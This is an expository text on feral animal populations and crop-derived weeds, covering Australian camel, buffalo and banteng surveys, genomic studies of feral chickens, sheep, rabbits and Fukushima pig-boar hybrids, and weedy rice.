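Since the 1980s, researchers have counted camels mostly from light aircraft. Observers count the animals in a strip of known width, and researchers scale the total up to the whole region. Observers miss some camels in plain view (perception bias) and others hidden by trees (availability bias). If two observers search the same strip independently, researchers can correct for perception bias by using the number of camels that only one observer saw to estimate how many both missed. This method does not correct for availability bias.

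Edwards, Saalfeld and Clifford (2004), in *Population trend of feral camels in the Northern Territory, Australia*, corrected their 2001 camel count only for perception bias, so they called the result a minimum. The correction raised the count from 52,329 to 80,533.

Applying the same correction factor to every survey raises the population estimates but doesn't change the growth rate. Pople and McLeod did this, using 1.54 throughout. Edwards and colleagues had used 1.81 for the earlier surveys, which raises the early estimates and makes later growth look slower. Chance affects the estimates more than the choice of factor does. Pople and McLeod's corrected figures for the Northern Territory double from about 18,000 in 1983 to 36,000 in 1984, which no camel population could do in a year. Camels live in scattered herds, so the count depends heavily on whether the aircraft happens to pass over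 a large one. The margin of error was over 70% in both years.

The national estimates are also a difficulty, because nobody has surveyed more than a fraction of the camels' range in recent decades. *The distribution and relative abundance of camels in Australia* (Short, Caughley and colleagues, 1988) reported the first national total from aerial surveys, and *Distribution and abundance of the feral camel (Camelus dromedarius) in Australia* (Saalfeld and Edwards, 2010) reported the highest total.

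| Date | Camels in Australia | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 15,000–20,000 | Interviews with landholders |
| 1983 | At least 43,000 | Aerial survey of much of the mainland |
| 2001 | At least 300,000 | Northern Territory survey, combined with an earlier one that included two other states |
| 2008 | About 1 million | Surveys of 12% of the range, extended to the rest |
| 2008, revised | About 600,000 | The same surveys, with new estimates for unsurveyed areas |
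| 2011 | About 750,000 | Surveys of about 20% of the range, some of them five years old |
| 2013 | About 300,000 | New surveys of 13% of the range, after culling |

The 1983 total of 43,000 camels seems to be a raw count. At 8% growth a year, the population would have reached only about 170,000 by 2001. If the 1983 observers missed the same proportion of camels as the 2001 observers did, the actual total was about 66,000, which would have grown to about 265,000. Undercounting in 1983 therefore probably explains much of the apparent increase to 300,000.

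According to Ninti One, researchers reached the figure of a million by assuming that camel numbers had grown by 10% a year since older counts, which gave 780,000, and then adding an assumed number for areas that nobody had surveyed. When they later remodelled the density in those areas, their estimate for 2008 fell to about 600,000. The lower estimate also fits the 2001 figure of 300,000 better. Reaching a million in seven years would have required growth of 19% a year, more than twice what camels seem able to manage, while reaching 600,000 would have required about 10%. This is not conclusive, because the 2001 figure was a minimum.

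### What the camel culls achieved

Between 2010 and 2013 the control project removed about 160,000 camels. Marksmen shot most of them from helicopters, and musterers collected some for meat. Over the last two of those years, the national estimate fell by 450,000, nearly three times the project's total removals.

Ninti One suggests that drought, fire and shooting by graziers account for part of the difference. Lethbridge, Saalfeld and Edwards (2016), in *Measured reductions in the density of camels*, compared aerial surveys from early and late in the project. In two of three zones, the decline roughly matched the number of camels removed. In the third, the Simpson Desert, the decline was much larger, possibly because drought had killed many camels. The 2011 estimate was probably also too high.

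The federal programme ended in 2013. Without any shooting or drought since then, 300,000 camels increasing by 8% a year would have reached about 750,000 by 2025. In April 2025, Williams gave a range from several hundred thousand up to a million. That range fits the projection, but it does not come from a new survey, and its upper end matches the 2008 figure that researchers later revised.

Local culls have only a brief effect because camels move so far. Williams describes a grazier in Western Australia who shoots nearly 800 a year on a station of about 3,900 square kilometres. At the project's target density of one camel per ten square kilometres, the station would hold only 390, so others must keep arriving, as pigeons did during the culls in Basel. Holding the national population at 300,000 would require removing about 24,000 camels a year.

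### Water buffalo on the northern floodplains

In 1849 Britain abandoned Port Essington, an outpost on the Cobourg Peninsula in far northern Australia. The settlers left behind cattle, Timor ponies, pigs, poultry, water buffalo and banteng, according to *Low genetic diversity in the bottlenecked population of endangered non-native banteng* (Bradshaw, Isagi and colleagues, 2007). The abandonment allows an unusually good comparison because several domesticated species lost their keepers in the same place in the same year. Pigs and buffalo went on to spread across much of northern Australia, but banteng did not.

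The British had also brought buffalo from Timor and nearby islands since the 1820s to supply meat and haul loads at other short-lived outposts, including one on Melville Island. Bradshaw and colleagues estimate that there were fewer than 80 founders in total.

The animals were swamp buffalo, which sweat little and cool themselves by wallowing. They eat coarse grasses and sedges and will wade to reach them. The northern floodplains fill every wet season and keep some pools and green feed through the dry months, much like the wetlands of South-East Asia where the buffalo's ancestors lived.

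The north of the Northern Territory had roughly 340,000 buffalo by the mid-1980s, which implies average growth of about 6% a year over a century and a half. The natural growth rate must have been higher, because hide hunters shot thousands of buffalo a year from the 1880s until their trade collapsed in the 1950s.

Buffalo also carried bovine tuberculosis and brucellosis, which threatened the cattle industry. A national campaign to eradicate the two diseases ran from 1970 to 1997. In its later years, teams shot or mustered buffalo across the western floodplains, including those in Kakadu National Park. They largely spared herds in eastern Arnhem Land, where there was little disease and few cattle. Buffalo numbers later recovered to an estimated 150,000 by about 2008.

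The law made this cull easier than the one for camels. Ninti One notes that the disease campaign had legal powers to enter land, while the camel project had to negotiate consent from landholders over 1.3 million square kilometres. Buffalo are also easier to find, because they must stay close to water in the dry season. Pople and McLeod point out that shooting and trapping at waterholes work less well on camels than on feral horses and donkeys, because camels form smaller herds and visit water less often.

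### Twenty banteng at Port Essington

People on Bali domesticated the wild banteng of South-East Asia, and Indonesian farmers still keep the descendants as Bali cattle. About 20 of these cattle arrived at Port Essington from Bali in 1849, shortly before the settlers left. Europeans largely forgot the herd until 1960, when it numbered at least 3,000 even though Aboriginal people had hunted it.

In 2007 Bradshaw and colleagues put the banteng population at between 5,000 and 7,000, or nearly three animals per square kilometre. They had lowered an earlier estimate because it overcorrected for animals that observers missed, whereas the first national camel count probably undercorrected. In their population model, the herd filled the peninsula within 50 to 60 years, which implies growth of 10 to 12% a year. Nobody counted the herd in those years, so these figures are reconstructions.

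The small number of founders left a clear genetic mark. Bradshaw and colleagues tested 53 banteng at 12 variable sites in their DNA and measured heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from the population will differ. It averaged 0.28, compared with 0.67 in healthy cattle breeds. A population loses a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of its heterozygosity in each generation, where Nₑ is its effective size. A few bulls father most of the calves, so the 20 founders had an effective size of only about seven, and the first generation alone lost about 7%. Over 22 generations, the total loss matches that of a herd with a constant effective size of about 13:

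0.67 × e^(−22 ÷ (2 × 13)) = 0.29

The estimate that Australia's banteng lost 58% of their genetic variation may be too high. Nobody tested the founders, and the Bali cattle that Bradshaw and colleagues used as one reference were partly zebu. Four zoo banteng of wild origin had a heterozygosity of 0.47. If the founders had the same heterozygosity, their descendants have lost about 40% of it. The feral buffalo, which had more founders, lost only about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43.

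The banteng multiplied 300-fold despite this loss. Inbreeding may still have lowered their survival or fertility, but measuring any such effect would require comparing them with an outbred herd in similar country.

These banteng are feral by the definition used here, because their ancestors were domesticated. Bradshaw, Isagi and colleagues (2006), in *Conservation Value of Non-Native Banteng in Northern Australia*, argue that the word may be inappropriate. They sequenced DNA from 54 of the animals and found no trace of other cattle, whereas most Bali cattle in Asia have mixed ancestry. But the Australian animals' ancestors were domesticated whether or not they crossbred with other cattle. The sites that distinguished banteng from other cattle were also all in DNA inherited only from the mother or only from the father, so the test could have missed a little cattle ancestry elsewhere in the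 genome.

The main concern is that managers might treat the banteng herd as a pest and try to eradicate it, as they once did with buffalo. Wild banteng in Asia numbered fewer than 5,000 at the time, so the Australian herd was probably larger than all the wild herds combined. Safari hunters shoot fewer than 150 a year, about 2.5% of the population, and the herd can easily replace them because it can grow by 10% a year.

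### Why the banteng never left

Bradshaw and colleagues attribute the banteng's small range to how little the animals move, having observed them travel only short distances each day. Herds in different parts of the peninsula also differ genetically, with about 7% of the measured variation lying between groups, which suggests that few animals breed far from where they were born. Low genetic diversity is a weak explanation for the small range, since it did not keep banteng from filling the peninsula.

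But staying close to home probably isn't the whole explanation. A population that advanced by only one kilometre a year would have covered more than 150 kilometres since 1849, enough to reach the mainland. Something near the base of the peninsula may have stopped them. Banteng graze heavily on the peninsula's coastal grasslands, and the woodland inland may have too little green feed for them in the dry season. Hunters could also have killed the few that wandered out, or buffalo could have displaced them. Genetic samples from inside the peninsula cannot show which of these factors matters most.

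A poor climate match probably does not explain why banteng have spread so little. Bali and the Cobourg Peninsula are less than three degrees of latitude apart, and both have a monsoon climate. All three species came from places similar to their current Australian ranges, which helps to explain why they survived but not how far they spread. A model that compared only climates would therefore probably predict too large a range for banteng. Camels also have much more suitable habitat in the desert than buffalo have in the wetlands.

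The lack of large predators helped all three species, though the effect is easiest to see in camels, whose population growth depends heavily on adult survival. The wild relatives of buffalo and banteng live with tigers and leopards in parts of Asia. In northern Australia, only saltwater crocodiles can regularly kill animals of that size, and only at the water's edge.

The idea that introduced animals thrive because they leave their parasites behind has less support here. A few founders probably carry fewer kinds of parasite than a whole native population. But the buffalo brought or caught two serious cattle diseases, and their population still reached several hundred thousand. The banteng lived beside abandoned cattle and buffalo and could have caught other diseases from them.

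## How fast wild traits return, and what genomes show

The banteng of Port Essington multiplied 300-fold despite losing much of their genetic variation, so they probably did not need to evolve much to live without people. Other feral animals have clearly changed. Tasmania's domestic rabbits turned grey within decades, and feral cocks are warier and more aggressive than farm ones. Changes like these might let domestic animals establish a population, or they might come only once the population is growing.

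### Three routes to a wilder animal

Some changes are plastic, meaning that an animal's body or behaviour develops differently because of its surroundings, without any genetic change. A partridge chick raised by a wary mother learns to hide, while a hatchery chick with the same genes does not. Plastic change happens within a lifetime and can affect every founder at once, but each generation has to develop it again.

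Selection on variation already in the stock takes longer. If some escaped animals carry a gene variant that helps them survive, their descendants gradually make up more of the population. Let p be the variant's share of all copies of the gene, and suppose that each copy leaves 1 + s times as many descendants as a rival copy. Then

p ÷ (1 − p) grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation

The table gives the time a variant needs to reach 95%.

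| Advantage per generation (s) | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 121 generations | 60 generations |
| 20% | 32 generations | 16 generations |
| 50% | 15 generations | 7 generations |

A wild trait takes far longer to return if it needs a new mutation than if the founders already carried the variant. In mammals, any particular change to one letter of DNA arises roughly once per 100 million copies in each generation. A herd of 2,000 cattle has 4,000 copies of each gene, so the change would take about 25,000 generations on average to appear. Recently feral animals therefore depend on the variants their founders carried. Göttert and Perry point out that breeders of pets and ornamental plants often mix stock from several wild sources, so founders may carry more variants than people expect.

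Crossing with wild relatives is the fastest way to acquire wild genes. A cross between a domestic and a wild animal is half wild after one generation. If its descendants keep mating with wild animals, the domestic share halves each time:

domestic share after n further crosses = (1/2)^(n + 1)

After three further crosses it is about 6%.

The three routes can produce animals that look alike. Gering and colleagues report that feral cocks, quail and guppies were more fearful, more aggressive and more alert to predators than domestic ones, but nobody has systematically separated learning from inheritance in such cases. One test is to hatch feral and domestic eggs under the same hens. Any remaining difference between the chicks is probably inherited, although the mother's condition can also affect them through the egg.

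Gut bacteria complicate the division further, because they affect an animal's health but are not part of its genome. Feral chickens have more varied gut bacteria than farmed ones, and those bacteria still have some resistance to farm antibiotics after the chickens have lived many generations in the wild.

### How a scan for selection works

Researchers can look for past selection in the DNA of living animals. When a helpful variant spreads, the DNA around it spreads too, because neighbouring DNA is usually inherited together. Most animals end up with nearly the same version of that stretch of chromosome. Geneticists call this a selective sweep.

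Researchers scan a genome by dividing it into short windows and measuring how much the animals vary in each. One measure is heterozygosity, which at a site with two variants is 2p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of one variant. It is 0.5 when both are equally common and 0.095 when one makes up 95%. A window with far less variation than the rest of the genome is a candidate sweep. Researchers can also compare two populations using F_ST, an index that is 0 where both have the same variants in the same proportions and 1 where each has only its own variant.

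A population with few founders loses diversity in some parts of the genome by chance, which can look like the effect of selection. The banteng herd would therefore be a poor subject for a selection scan.

Comparing feral animals with breeds that are not their ancestors is a more serious problem, and Gering and colleagues list it first among the limitations of earlier studies. Suppose a feral flock descends from backyard hens, 90% of which carried a variant that makes hens sit on their eggs. If researchers compare the flock with a modern laying strain in which only 10% carry it, the variant will seem to have spread in the wild, even if its frequency has not changed since the hens escaped.

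*Population structure and hybridisation in a population of Hawaiian feral chickens* argues that feral populations are unusually useful for studying selection because they begin from a well-defined domestic ancestor, whereas the wild ancestors of domestic animals are generally unavailable. This holds only where someone recorded which breed escaped and farmers still keep a similar one.

### The chickens of Kauai

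The best-known genome scan of a feral animal is of the Kauai chickens, a mix of junglefowl and domestic birds that storms set loose in the 1980s and 1990s. Johnsson, Gering and colleagues (2016), in *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken*, sequenced 23 birds from eight parts of the island. The team had earlier found 20 Kauai birds with the maternally inherited DNA of European domestic chickens and three with a type found only in the Pacific. A junglefowl's crow ends in a short syllable, and the Kauai cocks' crows ranged from the junglefowl form to the domestic one.

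Johnsson and colleagues measured heterozygosity in windows of 40,000 DNA letters. It averaged 0.36 in the Kauai birds and 0.29 in a set of domestic chickens, as one would expect if the Kauai birds had mixed ancestry. The researchers then picked out windows at least four standard deviations below the average, which for Kauai means below about 0.22. These windows formed 37 candidate regions in the Kauai birds and 91 in the domestic birds. The researchers also used Tajima's D, which detects an excess of rare variants like the one that builds up after a sweep, and found 62 regions. Both methods identified 17 of the same regions.

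Only eight of the 37 regions overlapped any of the 91 domestic ones, and five of the 17 overlapped a domestic region. Johnsson and colleagues conclude that selection in the wild mostly acts on different genes from those domestication changed. Two variants that breeders made universal in modern chickens still coexist with the older versions on Kauai, so the birds have survived there without reversing those changes.

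The overlap is small but far larger than chance would produce. The 91 domestic regions cover less than 1% of the windows scanned, so 37 regions placed at random would overlap them less than once on average. Some of the overlapping sweeps probably happened before the chickens escaped. If so, even fewer of the sweeps that occurred on Kauai involve genes that domestication changed.

The short time between the storms and the sampling is a reason for caution about the other regions. If chickens breed at about a year old, only 20 to 30 generations passed. A variant that started at 5% would need an advantage of about 27% in every generation to reach 95% in 25 generations, and one that started at 50% would need 12.5%. Advantages that large are possible for a trait such as sitting on eggs but unlikely at dozens of places in the genome at once.

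Some of the sweeps may therefore be older than the feral population. Johnsson and colleagues think it less likely that selection had already acted on the junglefowl, because about 25 of the 37 regions are closer to domestic chickens and only six to junglefowl. But some sweeps could still have occurred in the domestic breeds that escaped, which nobody has identified.

To find out what the genes in these regions do, the team used a laboratory cross between junglefowl and White Leghorns, a laying breed. They removed each hen's eggs daily for two weeks, then left the eggs with her for another two weeks. A broody hen stops laying once she has a clutch to sit on, so the difference between the number of eggs laid in the two periods measures broodiness. The activity of the gene *SEMA3A*, which lies in one of the Kauai regions, varied with broodiness. Three other genes in or near the regions were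 linked to comb size. Junglefowl of both sexes prefer mates with large combs.

The *SEMA3A* region in the Kauai birds looks more like that of junglefowl or meat chickens than that of laying hens. Johnsson and colleagues suggest that selection removed the laying hens' version, which makes sense because a hen that never sits on her eggs leaves no young. But if the birds that escaped were ordinary backyard chickens, few may have had that version to begin with.

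### Soay sheep: selection that researchers could watch

The Soay sheep of St Kilda provide better evidence of selection because researchers have followed families there since the 1960s. With a pedigree, they can count the lambs left by sheep with a given gene variant, so they do not have to infer past selection from DNA.

According to Gering and colleagues, dark Soay sheep are declining even though they tend to be larger and fitter than light ones. The gene for dark colour lies close to another stretch of DNA with opposite effects on size and fitness. The two are usually inherited together, so selection against that stretch also makes dark coats rarer. Gering and colleagues describe the light coat as the one breeders favoured, so a domestic trait is spreading in a flock that has lived without farmers for generations.

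Sheep horns show why selection sometimes keeps a domestic variant in a population without spreading it to every animal. One version of the gene *RXFP2* gives rams smaller horns, and Gering and colleagues attribute that version to breeders. Rams with small horns win fewer mates but live longer, and rams with one copy of each version do best overall. The gene has no detectable effect on ewes.

Because the mixed pair does best, neither version can eliminate the other. If rams with two large-horn copies leave a fraction s fewer young than mixed rams, and rams with two small-horn copies leave a fraction t fewer, the small-horn version settles at

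s ÷ (s + t)

With hypothetical losses of 10% and 30%, it would settle at 25% of the copies (0.1 ÷ 0.4). More time in the wild would not restore the ancestor's horns across the flock.

### Rabbits and the removal of domestic variants

Rabbits come closer to the popular idea of reversion. Uppsala University's *How the domestic rabbit became a marauding invader* (2024) reports that Pedro Andrade and colleagues sequenced nearly 300 rabbits, including animals from six feral populations in Europe, South America and Oceania. All six populations had both wild and domestic ancestry, although the researchers had expected to find domestic rabbits that had readapted to the wild.

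Selection had often removed the domestic variants, most thoroughly those that cause the most extreme traits. Albino and fully black rabbits are rare in feral populations, probably because predators see them easily. A variant that only dilutes coat colour often survives because it hardly affects camouflage. The researchers also found strong selection on genes involved in behaviour and the nervous system, which Andrade attributes to selection against tameness.

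Coat colour can return to normal long before the domestic variant disappears. A rabbit is albino only if it inherits the variant from both parents, so rabbits with one copy look normal and pass it on. If predators kill every albino before it breeds, a variant that starts at a share q falls after n generations to

q ÷ (1 + nq)

Suppose that half the gene copies in the founding rabbits are the albino variant, so that a quarter of the young are white. After eight generations, the variant's share is 10% and only one rabbit in 100 is white. Reducing that share to 1% would take another 90 generations. The population would therefore look almost entirely wild-coloured within a decade, but genetic testing would still find the domestic variant a century later.

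In a mixed population, researchers can look for selection by comparing each part of the genome with the whole. If a population's genome is 40% domestic overall but almost entirely wild around a coat-colour gene, selection has probably favoured the wild version there. Some wild versions may have come from domestic ancestors. *Genomic diversity and signatures of selection in meat and fancy rabbit breeds* reports that domestication changed variant frequencies only slightly at many places in the genome, so pet rabbits still carry many wild variants that selection can act on.

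All six populations have wild ancestry, which suggests that crossing with wild rabbits helps domestic rabbits go feral. But the study looked only at populations that survived. If most releases included some wild rabbits, most surviving populations would have wild ancestry even if the wild genes made no difference. Wild rabbits could also have joined some of the populations after they were established. Wild and domestic rabbits still interbreed, according to *Whole-Genome Sequencing-Based Population Genetic Analysis of Wild and Domestic Rabbit Breeds*.

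### Pigs and wild boar

Feral pigs lived in the United States long before they crossed with wild boar. *Detection and persistence of environmental DNA from an invasive, terrestrial mammal* dates the first wild-living pigs to the early 1500s, when Europeans brought domestic pigs to Florida. The pigs' maternal DNA is closely associated with European farm breeds. Landowners began to import wild boar for hunting only in the late nineteenth century, so pigs did not need recent boar ancestry to establish themselves there. Maternal DNA cannot show how much boar ancestry today's pigs have, because the offspring of a male wild boar and a feral sow inherit it only from the sow.

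Domestic genes can also benefit wild animals. *Unexpected but welcome. Artificially selected traits may increase fitness in wild boar*, a study of 62 pregnant sows, links them to higher fertility in some wild boar near farms. Many North American wolves have black coats because of a gene variant acquired from dogs. Gering and colleagues report that this variant has swept across the continent, possibly because it improves survival.

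At Fukushima, in Japan, researchers could study a cross between pigs and boar from its beginning. After the nuclear accident of March 2011, people had to leave the area within 20 kilometres of the power station, about 650 square kilometres of villages, farmland and forest according to *Mating of escaped domestic pigs with wild boar*. About 30,000 pigs escaped from abandoned farms.

Anderson, Negishi and colleagues (2021), in *Introgression dynamics from invasive pigs into wild boar*, tested 191 animals that looked like wild boar, collected in and around the evacuated zone between 2015 and 2018. Using maternal DNA and 24 variable sites in the rest of the genome, they found some pig ancestry in 31 of the animals (16%). Those 31 had an average pig share of only 8%, which gives an average of about 1.3% across all 191 (0.16 × 0.08).

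The pigs contributed far less to the gene pool than their numbers would suggest. The prefecture had an estimated 49,000 to 62,000 boar between 2014 and 2018. If 30,000 pigs had survived and bred as well as 62,000 boar, about a third of the combined gene pool would have come from pigs. Anderson and colleagues conclude that most of the pigs failed to adapt to the wild. Their true contribution is probably somewhat higher than 1.3%, because the sample excluded any animals that looked like pigs and the tests would miss most crosses from many generations back. Even so, it is low for a species that has gone feral in so many other places. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the pigs might have done better on land without wild boar.

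Pig ancestry declined with distance from the power station as well as with time. Hybrids within 20 kilometres had an average of 10% pig ancestry, compared with 2% between 20 and 40 kilometres. Beyond 40 kilometres, the researchers found one hybrid among 18 animals. As hybrids spread out, they mated mostly with pure boar, and each such mating halved the pig ancestry of the young.

A sow passes her maternal DNA to her young undiluted, so it can reveal a pig ancestor long after the other pig genes have gone. Eighteen animals had pig maternal DNA, but only two of them also had detectable pig DNA elsewhere. To explain this, Anderson and colleagues speculated in 2021 that female pigs and their descendants had survived poorly. Fukushima University's *Like Mother, Like Boar* (2026) describes a nearly opposite explanation, which Kaneko and Anderson published that year. Domestic sows can breed all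 year, while wild boar typically breed once a year. Kaneko and Anderson argue that the daughters of escaped sows inherited this rapid breeding and so passed through more generations, each of which diluted the pig genes further. Many animals with pig maternal DNA were more than five generations from the first cross.

The evidence for rapid breeding may be flawed. It is based on the finding that hybrids with pig maternal DNA had less pig ancestry in the rest of their genome than hybrids with boar maternal DNA. But researchers can identify a hybrid with boar maternal DNA only if it has enough pig DNA elsewhere to detect, whereas any animal with pig maternal DNA counts as a hybrid, however little other pig DNA it has. Hybrids with pig maternal DNA would therefore have less pig ancestry on average even if both groups bred at the same speed. Fukushima University does not say whether the researchers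 corrected for this.

It is also unclear how the descendants could keep a pig's breeding cycle while losing nearly all their other pig genes. Five further crosses with boar leave less than 2% of the genome from pigs, so the genes for year-round breeding would usually be lost too, unless selection kept them. Six generations in seven years is also possible without year-round breeding, if sows first give birth at about a year old and have one litter a year.

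### Brains

Most feral mammals keep the smaller brains of their domestic ancestors, but the pigs of the Galapagos Islands are a partial exception. People released them about 100 years ago, and the relative sizes of their specialised brain regions have since shifted from the farm-pig pattern partly back towards the wild one. That took 50 to 100 generations, at one to two years each. Some of the difference from farm pigs may predate the release if the founders came from an old breed. Regions that the pigs used more may also have grown through plastic change during their lifetimes.

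Dingoes have larger brains than domestic dogs of similar size. Their ancestors went feral between about 3,000 and 8,600 years ago, or roughly 1,000 to 2,900 generations at three years each. Gering and colleagues suggest that most other feral animals have had too little time to regain larger brains or lack the genetic variation to do so. Dingo brains may also never have shrunk as much as those of modern breeds, which people kept breeding selectively for thousands of years after dingoes left human care. Larger brains use more energy, so selection may not favour them in a feral animal that already finds enough to eat.

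### Do feral animals revert to their ancestors?

Some traits return towards the ancestral form, others stay domestic, and a few move further away from it.

| Trait | Population | Change in the wild | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous coat colours | Feral rabbits | Mostly lost | Selection, wild ancestry |
| Diluted coat colour | Feral rabbits | Often kept | Little selection |
| Light coat | Soay sheep | Becoming more common | Selection on neighbouring DNA |
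| Small horns | Soay sheep | Kept alongside large horns | Selection for mixed pairs |
| Domestic coat colours | Feral pigs in the Pacific | Still common | Weak selection against them, or selection for them |
| Wariness | Feral cocks, quail, guppies | Increased | Learning, selection or both |
| Brain volume | Most feral mammals studied | Unchanged | None |
| Proportions of brain regions | Galapagos pigs | Partly returned | Selection or plastic change |

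A wild trait can also return without the ancestral gene. *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories*, a study of feral cats on islands, reports that a complete return to an ancestral form is rare and that old traits can reappear through other genetic mechanisms. Some weedy rice has regained seed shedding through such a mechanism.

New surroundings can also favour traits that the ancestor did not have. *From wild to domestic and in between* found more variation in the skulls of feral rabbits outside the species' original range. It suggests that predators and conditions in the new places may select for new shapes, or that a lack of large predators in places such as Australia and New Zealand may let skulls vary more. The second explanation fits Australia poorly, since foxes, cats and dingoes all eat rabbits there. Rearing young from several of these populations under the same conditions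 would show how much of the variation is inherited.

### Does genetic change come before establishment or after it?

Most of the successful populations began to grow before selection had time to change them much. Five cats on Marion Island became about 2,100 within 26 years, and the cattle of Amsterdam Island came from breeds already suited to its climate. With so few founders, a population that shrank at first would have died out long before a helpful variant became common.

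A larger group might last long enough for selection to save it. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. Suppose that 300 sheep go wild in a place where ordinary sheep decline by 12% a year, but that 5% of them carry a trait that lets their line grow by 10%. If the trait passes intact from ewe to lamb, the number after t years is

285 × 0.88^t + 15 × 1.10^t

The flock falls to about 105 after 14 or 15 years and passes 300 again after 32. With only 30 sheep, the chance that none of them had the trait would be 21% (0.95^30), and one or two carriers could easily die by accident. A large release therefore brings more variation and a longer time before extinction.

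The Kimberley flock of more than 300 sheep did not recover in about 40 years, or roughly ten generations. Either too few sheep had traits that would have helped or those traits gave too little advantage. Breeding with wild relatives might have supplied better variants, but Australia has no native sheep. New Zealand's domestic ferrets are a more likely case of evolutionary rescue, because many of the cage-bred animals adapted poorly and people released at least 75,000. Nobody has tested whether the survivors differed genetically from those that died.

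Crossing with wild relatives is the genetic route most likely to come before a population spreads, since it can change the population at once. The rabbits that overran Australia had wild ancestry before they arrived, so the genetic difference preceded their spread, though domestic rabbits had established smaller populations without that ancestry. At Fukushima, crossing kept the pigs from persisting as a separate population, because the boar population absorbed their descendants. Crossing can also bring in harmful variants, as it did when Przewalski's horses bred with domestic horses.

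Geneticists have mostly studied populations that survived, so it is hard to tell whether a genetic change was necessary. Even if every successful flock had a variant, the failed flocks might have had it too. Johnsson and colleagues point out that they had no DNA from Kauai's birds from before selection acted on them. Old museum skins or bones from the island, if any have usable DNA, could show which variants the birds already had when the storms came.

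## Crops that became weeds, and crops that cannot

Unlike most feral animals, grain crops can rarely multiply in the wild without first changing genetically, because farmers have bred out the traits that let wild grasses sow themselves. Like a broad-breasted turkey, a wheat plant may grow well on open ground but leave no offspring.

De-domestication is the evolution of a free-living form, such as a weed, from a domesticated one. Botanists often use the word more narrowly to mean the loss of traits that a crop gained under domestication.

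### What farmers bred out of grain

Wild grasses drop their seeds as they ripen, a process botanists call shattering. A layer of weak cells forms where the seed joins its stalk, and the seed breaks off there. Early farmers could gather only the seed that was still on the plant, so the seed they sowed came increasingly from plants that kept it. Outside a field, birds and mice eat much of the grain that stays on the ear, and the rest sprouts in a clump beside the dead parent.

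Many wild seeds also lie dormant, waiting a season or more before they germinate even if the soil is warm and wet. Farmers want every seed to sprout soon after sowing, and annual crops have lost most of their dormancy. The cost of that loss is clear from a growth-rate sum for an annual plant:

annual growth rate = (share of seeds that germinate × seeds each leaves) + (share that stay dormant × their survival)

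Suppose each seedling leaves three seeds in a good year, but a drought kills every seedling in one year out of five. If all the seeds germinate, the first drought wipes out the population. If half the seeds stay dormant and 80% of those survive the year, the population grows by a factor of 1.9 in a good year and falls to 0.4 of its size in a drought. Over four good years and one drought, it grows about fivefold (1.9⁴ × 0.4 = 5.2).

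Farmers have bred crops to ripen evenly so that they can harvest a field in one pass. A late frost or a flock of finches can therefore destroy all the seed in a stand, whereas wild plants that flower over several weeks lose only part of theirs.

Maize is the extreme case. The ear of its wild ancestor, teosinte, falls apart into separate hard-cased grains. A maize cob holds several hundred kernels tightly, wrapped in husks, and cannot release them. If a whole cob falls and its kernels sprout, the seedlings crowd onto a patch of soil that could support only one of them, and few will grow large enough to bear seed. Harvesting machines do scatter loose kernels, so stray maize plants often come up in the next year's crop, but their cobs cannot release kernels either.

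Rice only has to regain the weak layer beneath each grain, which lets the grain drop, to sow itself again. Maize would need a cob that breaks up and husks that open, which probably takes more genetic changes. All maize has this problem, so, as with the silkworm, no older variety could go feral in place of the modern ones.

### Thirteen weeds from eight crops

Gering and colleagues count 23 crop-derived weeds and invaders, but the review behind that count, *Crops gone wild* (Ellstrand, Heredia and colleagues, 2010), lists only 13 lineages. Six of these descend from one crop alone, which agrees with Gering and colleagues' report that about half arose without crossing. Another six descend from crosses between a crop and a wild relative, and one from a cross between two kinds of cultivated rice.

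| Crop | Weedy or invasive descendants | Crossed with | Regained seed dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Weedy rice in north-east China, Bhutan and the south-eastern US (two types) | Nothing in two cases, another kind of crop rice in one, wild rice in one | All four |
| Sorghum | Johnsongrass, Columbus grass | Wild sorghums | Both |
| Rye | Feral rye, western US | Nothing | Yes |
| Bread wheat | Semi-wild wheat, Tibet | Nothing | Yes |
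| Finger millet | Weedy finger millet, Africa | Wild finger millet | Yes |
| Radish | Forrageiro, Brazil; California wild radish | Nothing; jointed charlock | Not reported |
| Sugar beet | Weed beet, Europe | Sea beet | Not reported |
| Artichoke | Artichoke thistle, California | Nothing | Not reported |

All nine lineages from grain crops regained the ability to scatter their seed. Farmers do not grow radishes, beets or artichokes for grain, so they had less reason to stop those plants from dropping seed. Four of the nine have a wild parent that could have supplied the trait. The other five have only crop ancestors, so they must have regained it through mutation or a new combination of crop genes. Increased dormancy is much less common, and Ellstrand and colleagues report it in three lineages, all rice.

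The list is probably far from complete. Ellstrand and colleagues included a plant only if people had cultivated its ancestor for at least 1,000 years and evidence showed that the weed was a worse pest than the plants it came from. They left out Canada's feral alfalfa, for example, which has diverged from the crop but does little harm. The list is therefore a poor guide to how many crops persist on waste ground without becoming pests.

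Some crops can become weeds without regaining any wild trait. The Brazilian radish called forrageiro evolved resistance to the herbicides that farmers in southern Brazil rely on when they sow without ploughing. Neither the crop nor its wild ancestors had that resistance.

Location matters for plants as it does for sheep. Cultivated radish crosses with jointed charlock in much of the world, but the hybrids have become a serious weed only in far western North America. Ellstrand and colleagues describe an experiment that compared such hybrids with charlock in Michigan and California. The hybrids did slightly worse than charlock in Michigan, but in California 22% more of them survived and they produced 3.7 times as many seeds over their lives.

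### Tracing weedy rice to the crop

Weedy rice grows in and beside rice fields, drops its grain before harvest and lowers the yield of the crop around it. *Advances in Research on the Biological Characteristics of Weedy Rice* (2025) reports it in more than 50 countries. Botanists long disagreed about whether it was a wild rice that had come to resemble the crop, a descendant of the crop, or a hybrid.

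Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse genetic mechanisms underlie worldwide convergent rice feralization*, compared the genomes of 524 weedy rice plants from 16 countries with those of 426 cultivated and 53 wild ones, at 16.2 million variable positions. The weeds fell into three groups, each matching a different type of cultivated rice, and none was closest to wild rice. This suggests that weedy rice arose more than once, because weeds with a single origin should resemble one another more than they resemble any crop. The weeds also lack variation in the same parts of the genome where domestication removed it from the crop.

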